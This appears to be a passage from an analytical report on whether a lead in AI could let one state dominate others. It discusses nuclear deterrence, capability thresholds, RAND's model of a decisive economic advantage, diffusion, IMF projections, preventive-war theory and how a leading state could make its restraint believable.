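Attacks on command networks face similar problems. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that a state can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that even a superintelligent AI using exotic weapons would probably miss dozens of warheads. A state could also set its forces to retaliate automatically if an attack cut off its leaders, as the Soviet Dead Hand system was meant to do. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) examines this option, which some American strategists have recommended. Automatic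 retaliation makes a disarming strike less attractive, but a false alarm could then start a nuclear war with nobody able to stop it.

Much of the disagreement is about speed. Most of Winter-Levy's objections assume that a rival has time to respond, and Lalwani concedes that a very fast advance in AI could change the calculation. Generous and colleagues point out that nuclear forces change slowly. Builders started the first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031, and even a modest change to a warhead takes about a decade. Adding decoys or moving launchers more often takes less time, though. The leading state also needs time to build hardware, and thousands of new satellites would be hard to hide.

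On present evidence, a lead of about six months would not let either the United States or China disarm the other. Nobody has good evidence about what a lead of many years, combined with very cheap manufacturing, would allow.

A state that leads in AI might also get around deterrence without disarming anyone. Generous and colleagues note that deterrence depends on the aggressor expecting to get caught. If AI let a state cause serious damage without leaving a trace, the victim would still have its missiles but no clear target.

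Even an overwhelming weapon would not guarantee that other states obey. Weisiger argues that such "wonder-weapons" would not remove several constraints on turning military strength into political results, and might make some of them worse. For example, the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 did not make the Soviet Union submit.

### Thresholds and the size of the step

In the table of launchers, gradual improvement in the leader's ability leads to abrupt changes in the consequences. Its chance of destroying each launcher could rise from 50 to 90 per cent over many years with almost no effect on its power, but a rise from 99 to 99.9 per cent could change its whole relationship with the other state. The same is true of any outcome that depends on everything going right at once, so a forecaster who looks only at the harm done so far will get little warning.

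Pruet and colleagues describe another threshold, in planning. Some moves in war look good but turn out to be traps several decisions later. If a trap closes at the tenth decision, a planner who can see nine decisions ahead will walk into it, while one who can see ten will avoid it and can set the same trap for others. A small gain in foresight would then make a whole class of operations possible, although they have no measurements of how often real campaigns contain such traps.

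They distinguish AI that improves gradually as resources grow from AI that improves abruptly, with "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas, as a middle case. A follower has little reason to make a preventive attack if progress is gradual, but much more if it is abrupt. They also observe that a model's abilities have tended to rise together. If that continues, the first country to cross one threshold would be the first to cross many. But Kimi K3 led a coding leaderboard and did badly at cyberattacks, which suggests the pattern is not reliable.

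A state may need a large AI lead before it can dominate others. People who want to race seem to assume that at some level of capability N, AI lets its owner dominate everyone at level N − 1. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) finds it just as plausible that no single level does this, and that a state might need to be at level 30 while its rivals were at level 15. The paper cites Ding and Dafoe, who think military strength depends mostly on having large numbers of important weapons such as drones, which a more capable model cannot produce without factories.

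This argument depends partly on how much progress each level represents. If each level is a day's progress, no single step could plausibly be decisive, but a step worth two years might be. The table of launchers also shows how a small improvement could decide the outcome if everything else were already in place.

A useful test of whether an AI lead gives a state power over others is to compare the follower's lag with the time the leader needs to use its advantage. Suppose the leader's AI designs a way to track submarines, and the follower's AI reaches the same level six months later. If the leader needs five years to build the tracking system, the follower has four and a half years to design countermeasures with equally good AI. The follower may still lose if it has far fewer chips or factories, but its lag in AI will not be the reason. Cyberattacks can take much less time to carry out. A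 state that discovers a serious flaw in the software running another country's power grid could exploit it within days, so even a two-month lead might be enough.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument is therefore strong for weapons that take years to build and much weaker for cyberattacks. It would also weaken if AI sped up its own development, because a six-month lag might then span fifteen levels. They leave open whether this will happen, and they expect theft and sabotage to keep most leads short.

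Governments might not notice when a rival crosses a threshold. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* names this as one of the main differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Seismic instruments abroad can detect a nuclear test, but a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS study, says the chips, power supplies and skilled staff behind an AI programme mostly have civilian uses, so finding them proves little.

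Belief in a threshold can be dangerous even if none exists. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage is itself a security risk, because it drives an all-out race.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 governments saw an early example of such a jump in cyber capability. Anthropic had built a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could reportedly find and exploit thousands of previously unknown software flaws by itself. Anthropic restricted access to it, so a private company made the first decision about which institutions would get the strongest known tool for finding their own weaknesses. CAISI was able to test the model.

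Frederick Kempe, who heads the Atlantic Council, reported that during that month's meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, central bankers and other financial leaders privately brought up Mythos as often as slow growth, energy prices or debt. Kempe feared for banks, internet services and water treatment. He thought the model gave a glimpse of a world in which whoever can exploit AI first has the advantage.

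His column describes alarm but no attack, and it names no government that won a concession from another because of the model. A state that had used such a tool for spying would have good reason to keep quiet, and its victims might not know, so public reports are a poor guide to the amount of secret damage. Attackers also can't use a flaw once a bank or software company has repaired it.

The clearest harm to other countries came in June, when the US government cut foreign users off from a later model, Mythos 5. The government could put other countries at a disadvantage without attacking them because it controlled access to something they wanted.

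The capability lead may have been brief. A senior American official told Kempe in April that OpenAI and Google were not far behind. If the finding reported by the House committees is right, an open-weight Chinese model ended the lead in building exploits after about five months. Five months is long enough to break into or repair a great many networks, though far too short to build a missile defence.

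## Does a lead shrink or grow with time?

A technological lead shrinks when followers copy the technology faster than the leader improves it, and grows when the leader can use its advantage to get further ahead. A lead in AI could do either. Rivals can copy models quickly, but a country with better AI may also be able to develop AI faster, or to earn the money for more chips.

Over a couple of decades, whether a lead shrinks or grows could matter far more than its size today. A lead of about six months, roughly what the United States has over China, might fade away by the 2040s or leave one country a hundred times richer than the other. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) presents a detailed economic model, built at the think tank RAND, in which both kinds of outcome are common.

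Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that keeps widening when the follower can no longer restore the balance in time. The term refers only to income, not to the power to make others obey.

### How the RAND model works

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower. Each makes a single all-purpose good with capital, human workers and AI that can do any job a person can. It tracks three gaps between them:

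- x, the gap in technology quality, meaning how productive each unit of work is
- z, the gap in deployment, meaning how much work AI does across the economy
- h, the gap in hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity available to run AI

Sytsma measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 is parity, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. In slightly simplified notation, the gaps change at these rates:

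dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The first term in each equation (φ, ξ or ψ) represents a head start, which might come from better laboratories or more favourable regulation. With φ at 0.5, the leader's technology would be about 65 per cent better than the follower's after a year. The head start lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades.

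The terms with λ describe how a gap's current size affects its growth. If λx is negative, the technology gap closes as the follower copies the leader. At −0.14, it halves about every five years. If λx is positive, the gap widens because better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, which writers on AI often call an intelligence explosion. In the simulations, λz and λh are always negative, so the gaps in deployment and hardware would close if nothing else acted on them.

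The other terms link the gaps to each other. The leader learns from using AI at scale, with strength β, but only from the AI it has the hardware to run, so the first equation uses the smaller of z and h. Better technology leads to wider use, with strength ρ. If deployment runs ahead of hardware, the shortage pulls deployment back, with strength τ. A leader with more income buys more hardware, with strength μ.

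The income gap y is:

y = αk + (1 − α)(x + z)

Here k is the gap in capital per person, and α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. When hardware is scarce, h replaces z. If investors respond quickly, capital grows in line with productivity and the formula simplifies to y = x + z. If they respond slowly, the income gap opens later, but it still opens as long as hardware is plentiful.

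### How a lead can grow without self-improving AI

Suppose that AI does not speed up its own development, so λx is negative and the follower steadily copies the leader's technology. Once the head start has faded, the lead can still grow if:

βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of a loop in which better AI and wider use reinforce each other. The right side is the strength of the forces that close the gaps. Both λs are negative, so their product is positive.

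The condition comes from a short calculation. If the technology gap stayed at x, the deployment gap would settle at ρx/|λz|, where gains from better technology equal losses from imitation and market saturation. Learning from that much deployment adds βρx/|λz| a year to the technology gap, while copying removes |λx|x. The gap grows if learning adds more than copying removes. Sytsma calls this process a development flywheel.

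When hardware is short, the loop runs through investment instead. The leader spends part of its extra income on hardware, runs more AI, learns from it and earns still more. This hardware loop widens the gap if:

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Sytsma gives parameter values for several imagined futures. In the "scaling wall", learning is weak and every lead fades fast. In the "development flywheel", leads fade almost as fast but learning is very strong. The "stable gap" lies between them. Putting his values into the two conditions gives:

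| Future | Learning loop: βρ and λxλz | Hardware loop: βμ and λx(λh + μ) | Result over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625 | 0.0005 < 0.06 | The follower catches up |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225 | 0.01 < 0.015 | A limited gap persists |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04 | 0.09 > 0.02 | The gap becomes enormous |

The stable gap meets the condition for the learning loop, so it would also grow if hardware were unlimited. Only the hardware shortage prevents this. Even with the shortage, the technology gap takes about 30 years to halve at these values, so it would look permanent to most people living through it. In the flywheel case, the shortage only slows the growth. The logarithmic gap doubles about every four and a half years, rather than about once a year as it would with unlimited hardware.

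In the flywheel case, Sytsma assumed fast copying in every field and AI no more productive than a person, and the lead still kept growing. This shows that a runaway lead is possible, but he also set β and ρ at 0.9, close to the top of the range he considers, and nobody has measured either.

### What 4,000 simulations found

The true values are unknown, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random. He based the range for deployment on the spread of smartphones, which went from 10 to 50 per cent of people in four years, and the range for hardware on the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. The range for μ runs from roughly today's spending on cloud computing, a few tenths of a per cent of world output, to a wartime level of 10 per cent. He had no evidence for β and ρ, so he used the full range from 0 to 1.

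Across all the runs, the lead faded in about 21 per cent. In about 51 per cent, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the remaining 28 per cent the model was diverging but had not reached that mark. The length of the head start made some difference:

| Head start | Lead fades (fast / slow investment) | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
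|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start hardly affects whether the lead fades, but it does affect how large a growing lead becomes in 20 years. A head start here is the time during which the leader gets outside help, and the size of that help varies from run to run. It is different from the lag that evaluators measure.

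A 100-fold gap in income is an extreme outcome. The leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to reach it in 20 years, starting from equal incomes. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, that would be ten times the follower's entire income each year.

The results also fall into two groups with little between them. In the diverging runs that did not reach 100-fold, the leader ended up only about 1.3 times as rich on average. The reason is that the model makes the logarithm of the ratio grow exponentially, which makes the ratio itself grow far faster than that. Take a leader that starts out 28 per cent richer, a logarithmic gap of 0.25, and let that gap change at a constant rate:

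| Yearly change in the logarithmic gap | Leader's income divided by follower's after 20 years |
|---|---|
| −5% | 1.1 |
| +5% | 2 |
| +10% | 6 |
| +15% | 150 |
| +20% | 850,000 |

Nobody could measure the rate precisely enough to tell 10 per cent from 15, yet 15 per cent makes the gap about 24 times as large. This kind of model also stops being believable in the bottom row, where the gap grows without limit. Sytsma notes that if copying got stronger as the gap widened, the gap would become very large but stay finite.

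Nearly all the 100-fold gaps came from self-reinforcing technology. Of the 2,024 runs that reached such a gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had a positive λx. The hardware loop drove 80 and the learning loop only 2, although on Sytsma's ranges about 86 per cent of the draws without self-reinforcement meet the condition for the learning loop. The learning loop drove so few because a leader whose deployment grows quickly soon runs short of hardware, and then the hardware loop takes over or the lead fades.

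The gap also grew faster with self-reinforcing technology. In a summary of the study, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years with such technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

### Early and late intervention

Sytsma then tested what the follower could do about a growing lead. He took the runs that ended in a 100-fold gap, stopped each when the leader was five times as rich as the follower, and changed some parameters from then on.

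One policy, full-stack denial, combines tight controls on advanced chips with limits on the supply chains the leader needs to expand. In the model it weakens learning and reinvestment, worsens the hardware shortage and makes the leader's advantages fade faster. The other policy, ecosystem containment, uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of third countries. The follower avoided a 100-fold gap by year 20 in these shares of runs:

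| Policy | Strength | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed against self-reinforcing technology, it delayed the 100-fold gap by only 1.3 years on average. It helped if the follower began while the gap was still small, and strong denial then worked in about 25 per cent of runs with this technology.

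Sytsma concludes that early, weak action works better than late, strong action. His results support this less consistently than he suggests. Without self-reinforcement, strong denial worked about equally well at all the early starting points he tried, and at a fivefold gap the result was 30 per cent with weak denial and 93 per cent with strong denial. Those percentages also come from only about 80 runs.

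Denial did poorly against self-reinforcing technology partly because the intervention was small. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while the positive values in the simulations average about 0.25, so most of the self-reinforcement remains. A policy that cut it by half might do much better, but the study doesn't test or describe one. It also doesn't explain how a country with a fifth of the leader's income could cut off the leader's supply of chips.

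### Why these shares are not forecasts

Sytsma warns against treating the simulations as forecasts, so they do not establish a 51 per cent chance of a 100-fold gap. Some arithmetic that is not in his study shows how wrong that figure could be as a forecast.

Sytsma draws λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and technology is self-reinforcing when λx is positive. Positive values cover 0.50 of the range's 0.80 width, so about 62 per cent of the runs have self-reinforcing technology by assumption. With the other parameters in their ranges, any positive λx makes the model diverge. Most of the 79 per cent of runs that diverge therefore do so because of the range Sytsma chose for λx.

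About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should therefore have a positive λx, and 1,942 of them reached the 100-fold gap, which is about 78 per cent. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 reached it, or about 5 per cent. A reader can combine these two rates with their own view of how likely self-reinforcing technology is:

| Chance that technology reinforces itself | Resulting chance of a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|
| 62% (the simulations) | 51% |
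| 50% | 42% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 1% | 6% |

So a reader who gives self-reinforcement a 10 per cent chance gets about 13 per cent from the same simulations. That figure still depends on the model's other assumptions, including that a self-reinforcement of 0.50 is as likely as one of 0.05.

The upper limit of 0.50 is itself a rough calculation. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software now improves by about 1.4 logarithmic points a year, equivalent to doubling every six months. The researchers Eth and Davidson suggest that automating AI research could make this three to six times faster, and he takes four. He then assumes that half of software progress counts towards technology quality and that a quarter of the speed-up survives copying by the follower:

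0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

Past data give some support for the half, but the quarter is an assumption. If a tenth of the speed-up survived rather than a quarter, the limit would be 0.21, and about 41 per cent of draws would be positive instead of 62 per cent.

Using this number as λx raises a further problem. The number measures how much faster the leader's technology improves, in logarithmic points a year. The model multiplies λx by the existing gap, so it matches the estimate only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. At larger gaps, the model speeds the leader up by more than the estimate implies.

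The study is still useful because it shows that a lead can grow even while technology spreads, and it identifies λx as the number to argue about. Of two people who disagree only about λx, one can expect parity and the other a 100-fold gap.

### The model's main assumptions

The model's most important assumption is that AI can replace all human labour. This means a country can expand its workforce as fast as it can run more AI, and people never hold production back. An appendix relaxes the assumption with a standard formula in which AI and people are imperfect substitutes. If AI already does nine times as much work as people, a 10 per cent lead in deployment adds about 9 per cent to a country's effective labour under perfect substitution. It adds about 7.5 per cent if the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 2. Sytsma reasonably concludes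 that imperfect substitution would affect when a country could gain a decisive advantage more than whether it could gain one.

But his discussion covers elasticities above 1. Below 1, neither AI nor people can easily replace the other, and the same formula gives the opposite result. As AI becomes abundant, each further increase adds less to output, until the number of people limits it. This could happen if some essential work still required a human, for technical or legal reasons. A leader with a thousand times as much AI would then be only modestly richer.

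The model also keeps its parameters constant for 20 years, though Sytsma accepts that they would probably change. For example, learning from deployment might get stronger as AI systems become more sophisticated, and copying might speed up when there is more to gain from it. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, expect an S-shaped curve, in which a country's AI grows quickly until it runs short of electricity, water, chips or skilled staff. Extra chips would not help a country that lacked the electricity to run them. Foreign resources could delay the levelling-off but not prevent it. Their model is a diagram of causes without numbers, so it cannot show whether growth would level off at a twofold gap or a thousandfold one. If growth levelled off soon, the follower would have time to catch up.

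The model leaves out loss of control by assuming that AI always does what its operators want, although a country that rushed to deploy AI everywhere would also be the most exposed if it went wrong. The model also leaves out third countries and trade in goods between the two economies. In reality, a follower could buy the leader's AI services and grow richer by using them.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

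In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson, one of the two researchers behind the speed-up estimate, asks whether a country could come to produce more than 99 per cent of world output through growth alone, without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions tentative.

His argument starts from the way that growth might work once AI can replace labour. Today countries at the frontier grow at roughly constant rates, and a country that is eight times as large as another stays eight times as large. But if an economy can turn output into more AI and robots, it can turn output into more workers, which produce more output. The growth rate then rises as the economy expands. Davidson uses the formula:

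Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's initial output and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so a country with twice the output grows at twice the rate. Suppose one country starts with an output of 100 and initially grows at 3 per cent a year, while another starts with 50 and initially grows at 1.5 per cent. The first is 11 times as large as the second after 30 years and about 100 times as large after 33. Four months later the formula gives the first country infinite output, so it must fail before then, but a lead could become enormous long before growth reached any physical limit.

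Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc would therefore need to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

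No country can make everything it needs, and none could produce advanced chips alone without a large loss of productivity. Davidson replies that a leader might accept even a threefold fall in output if its economy were doubling every year or faster, since it would soon recover. It could also cut its ties to other countries gradually and avoid the fall.

### The case for diffusion

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that followers can copy. History supports this. Sytsma's summary notes that Britain lost its lead in machinery despite active efforts to protect it, and that America's lead in semiconductors also eroded. In the second half of the twentieth century, Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States by adopting existing technologies.

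AI may be even easier to copy than machinery. According to Davidson, when OpenAI announced its o1 reasoning model, a published graph of how performance rose with computing power was enough to make similar systems much easier to reproduce. Selling access to an AI also lets competitors train their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation. Robots and phones are hard to protect too, because a buyer can take them apart.

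Trade would spread the technology further. If American companies had abundant AI, they would earn the most by combining it with the workers, factories and raw materials of other countries. Davidson imagines American AI systems showing workers in Germany how to build robots with the machines they already have. The factories and the first robots would be in Germany, and those robots could then build more. American companies would compete fiercely for this business. To stop them, the US government would have to block sales that made the United States richer, and Chinese companies might win the customers instead.

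He concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. Such an effort might come from a small group that had seized power or from a bloc of allies that extended today's export controls on chips. He is unsure whether diffusion would keep an American-led bloc below 90 per cent of world output.

A temporary lead could also become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody else could reach. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took control of the rest would no longer need better technology to stay ahead. This is the most speculative part of the essay, and Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 60 per cent of such resources.

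A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks the paper overestimates diffusion. The reader argues that spying, leaks and imitation happen at human speed and would not become 100 times faster just because the leader's progress did. If stealing a design and putting it to use takes six months, a thief today ends up six months behind, but a thief stealing from a leader progressing 100 times as fast would end up 50 years behind at today's rate of progress.

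This point is strong for software but weaker for the physical economy. A factory takes time to build in the leading country as well, and Davidson estimates that the stock of machines and buildings would double about once a year after AGI. The follower could also use AI to help it copy the leader, though its AI would be worse.

A constant lag can also mean a growing gap in output, as it does in AI capability. Suppose a follower country always reaches the leader's level of output exactly six months later, so that diffusion works equally well however fast economies grow. If economies double every 30 years, as they have in recent history, the leader produces only about 1 per cent more than the follower. If they double every year, the leader produces 41 per cent more, and if they double every month, it produces 64 times as much.

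Sytsma's summary adds that having the same models would not by itself close the economic gap. DeepSeek's R1 brought a Chinese laboratory close to the American frontier but did not give China more data centres. But China has shown that it can build infrastructure and deploy technology on a huge scale, so the hardware loop could eventually favour the country with the weaker models.

### The much smaller gaps in IMF and UN projections

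Economists at international organisations also expect AI to widen the gaps between countries, but by far less. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, estimates that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. Better preparation for AI and better access to it would help poorer countries, but probably not enough to make up the difference.

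The effects on growth are modest to begin with. News First's *AI surge could widen global inequality, warns IMF chief* (2025) reports an IMF estimate that AI could add between 0.1 and 0.8 per cent to global growth, which is now about 3 per cent a year. If, for example, rich countries gained 0.8 percentage points of growth a year and poor ones 0.4, the ratio between their incomes after 20 years would be about 8 per cent higher than without AI. In half of Sytsma's simulations, the ratio between leader and follower rises to 100 or more.

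The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) is more worried about inequality than these numbers might suggest. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* points out that two in three people already use AI in some rich countries, compared with about 5 per cent in many poor ones. Its regional chief economist, Philip Schellekens, told reporters that AI could increase inequality between countries after 50 years of convergence, according to Khaleej Times' *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns* (2025). But the report's growth figure is again small by RAND's standards. AI could add about two percentage points a year to growth in Asia and the Pacific, according to PM Global's *New UNDP report warns AI could widen global inequality*. If one region gained that much for 20 years and another gained nothing, the first would end up about 50 per cent further ahead.

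These projections mostly compare rich countries with poor ones, while RAND compares two blocs racing at the frontier. Their different treatment of how AI affects work explains much more of the large gap between their results than the choice of countries does. The IMF estimated that AI would affect about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies, 40 per cent in emerging ones and 26 per cent in low-income countries (Georgieva, 2024, *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let's Make Sure It Benefits Humanity*). In the advanced economies, about half of those jobs might benefit, and the other half might lose some of their tasks. By contrast, AI can do every job in both economies in Sytsma's model.

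How a model treats feedback matters just as much. According to a column on the IMF paper for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, the team estimated the productivity gain from which jobs AI affects, how well prepared each country is, and what access it has. A rich country gets a larger gain because it starts with more office work and better infrastructure. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, finds the same pattern in the short run. In RAND's model, by contrast, each year's lead helps produce the next year's, so small differences compound.

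The IMF's method is better grounded in data, because it relies on jobs and infrastructure that economists can observe today. That also makes it a poor guide to a world in which AI does most of the research. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), an earlier RAND study by the same author, compared economies that use AI as a tool with economies that let AI agents work on their own. It projected that by 2045 growth would be at least 25 percentage points higher in the economies where agents made up 90 per cent or more of the research workforce, with smaller gains where their share was lower. If that is right, growth during partial automation could look much like the IMF's projections even in a world heading for RAND's 100-fold gap.

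## How do the leader's choices and its rivals' reactions change the harm?

The harm from a lead depends heavily on what the leading government wants and how its rivals respond. A country a hundred times richer than its rival could trade with it peacefully or wipe it out, and growth models cannot predict which because they do not represent anyone's decisions. Many of the people who will make those decisions are not yet in office.

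### The leader's intentions

Other governments have conflicting evidence about how the United States would use a decisive lead. The United States has promised to respect other countries' sovereignty, for example in the UN Charter. But Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that statements like this give China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security.

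Even if we knew exactly what a country's current leaders want, we could not be sure how it would use a large AI lead. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that new people take office, and that those already there may become more aggressive once domination is possible. A state's past behaviour is also a weak guide, because other countries could still punish it then, and they might not be able to if its lead grew large enough.

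### Why a rival might attack first

War is so destructive that both sides should prefer a deal that gives each roughly what it could expect to win by fighting. One reason states sometimes fight anyway, Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is that a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep today's deal. Powell (2006) showed that the same problem lies behind several kinds of war, and that it leads to fighting when power shifts by more than the two sides would save by staying at peace.

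Suppose a leader and a follower are in dispute over something worth 100. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today, and fighting it would lose each of them 15, whoever wins. The follower can therefore expect 50 − 15 = 35 from fighting now.

If AI raises the leader's chance of winning to 70 per cent, the leader will expect 70 − 15 = 55 from a war and will not settle for less. That leaves up to 45 for the follower, which is more than the 35 it can expect from attacking now, so it may do better to wait. If the leader's chance rises to 90 per cent, the leader will insist on at least 75. The follower would then get at most 25, so it does better to attack now.

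For a prize V, a leader whose chance of winning rises from p to p + Δ, and war costs of cL for the leader and cF for the follower, the follower compares:

fighting now: (1 − p)V − cF

the best peace it can expect later: V − [(p + Δ)V − cL]

The first is larger when:

ΔV > cL + cF

In the example the combined costs are 30, so the follower attacks if it expects the leader's chance to rise above 80 per cent.

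A modest change in the follower's beliefs can be enough to start a war. Suppose the follower does not know whether the leader will reach 70 or 90 per cent, and gives the higher figure a probability of q. Waiting is then worth at most 45 − 20q, and attacking is the better choice once q exceeds one half. An intelligence report that raised q from 45 to 55 per cent would lead the follower to attack, raising the damage from zero to 30, even if the leader's AI and intentions had not changed.

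Fearon stresses that the follower attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the leader is stronger, not because it expects the leader to attack later. This can happen even if the two states agree about the balance of power, understand each other's motives and want to avoid a war, so better intelligence and goodwill would not remove the problem. He suggests that a rising state might avoid an attack by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. A leader in AI could perhaps do this by sharing chips or access to its models, though it would give up part of its lead.

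The exact threshold depends on assumptions about bargaining and about the costs of war. Fighting now is worth 35 to the follower in every row of this table:

| Assumption | Best peace if the leader's chance rises to 70% | Best peace if it rises to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| The leader concedes as much as it credibly can | 45: peace | 25: attack |
| The leader dictates the later terms, as in Fearon's model, and pays nothing in advance | 15: attack | 0: attack |
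| War destroys 30 per cent of the prize, as in one of Powell's models, and has no other cost | 51: peace | 37: peace |

All three assumptions are reasonable, and each leads to a different pattern of war and peace. The argument explains why a preventive attack could be rational, but a forecaster cannot use it to estimate how large a lead would provoke one.

A cost of 15 is also low for a war between nuclear powers. If war cost each side more than 25, no shift from an even balance could justify an attack, because the leader's chance of winning cannot rise by more than 50 points. But the follower might still attack if it expects AI to lower the leader's costs in a later war, for example by defeating the follower's nuclear deterrent. With costs of 30 each, fighting now is worth 20 to the follower. If the leader's chance rose to 90 per cent and its costs stayed at 30, the follower could still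 hope for 40 by waiting. If the leader's costs fell to zero, the follower could hope for only 10 by waiting, so it would attack now.

A nuclear power might also attack because it expected the fighting to stay limited. Katzke and Futerman think a rival could expect this of a cyber or conventional strike on data centres and chip factories. Such a strike could be more likely because it seems safe.

Writers who start from this theory disagree about how much danger it implies. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because of the commitment problem. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range of opinion and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. Burdette and colleagues describe six ways AI could cause the next big war,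 but say in their title that it "probably won't".

### Can a leader make its restraint believable?

A leader could try to remove the motive for an attack by showing that it would never threaten its rivals' survival, however strong it became. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint. Their paper includes a simple formula for how convincing it has to be. Let p be the chance that a restrained leader later turns aggressive, c the rival's cost of going to war now, and V its loss if the leader comes to dominate it. The rival holds off only if:

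p ≤ c/V

If the rival would lose 15 units from war and 100 from domination, it will tolerate up to a 15 per cent chance of aggression by the leader. The leader therefore only has to convince the rival that the risk is no higher than that.

The length of the lead also affects how a rival reacts. Suppose each new government in the leading country had a 10 per cent chance of being aggressive. The rival's risk of facing at least one aggressive government would be 10 per cent if the lead lasted for one government and 19 per cent if it lasted for two. A rival that would accept a risk of no more than 15 per cent would tolerate the shorter lead but attack to prevent the longer one.

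Patell and Guest examine four kinds of costly signal and a more speculative set of guarantees:

| Commitment | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands: the leader suffers if it breaks its promise | A public promise to respect other countries' sovereignty | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk costs: the leader pays now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI systems follow published rules | An aggressive leader would pay too |
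| Instalment costs: the leader pays in the future, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same research | An aggressive leader would pay too |
| Reducible costs: the leader pays now and recovers the money if it keeps its promise | Assets that a third party holds | AI may make the leader so rich that it can afford the loss |
| Foreclosure guarantees: domination becomes impossible | Weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack | Rivals cannot easily check that the leader has no other weapons |

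Sunk and instalment costs can't show that a leader is peaceful, because an aggressive leader has more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an early war. Any cost high enough to deter an aggressive leader from signalling peace would also deter a peaceful one.

A public promise can work in the model, but only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. Even an aggressive leader would then keep its promise, so the rival would not need to know which kind of leader it faced. Real penalties are probably much too small. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit, and foreign governments might have no way to punish a state that dominated them.

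Congress could make it somewhat harder for a president to launch an attack by taking more control over the use of force. Presidents ordered air strikes in Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025 without its prior approval. But depending on its wording, a new law might not cover an AI-run first strike, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. A bill from 2014, which never passed, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

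One proposal would deter the United States from attacking a rival by housing many of its AI chips in a country it did not control. The United States would use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. The United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

Technical guarantees are hard to prove. Developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably refuse a whole class of requests, and a rival would also need to know that no secret system existed. Even an AI that refused to help with weapons might contribute to ordinary research that later led to a weapon.

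Some signals could also backfire. If the Pentagon announced stricter oversight of secret weapons derived from AI, other countries might conclude that it would soon have such weapons.
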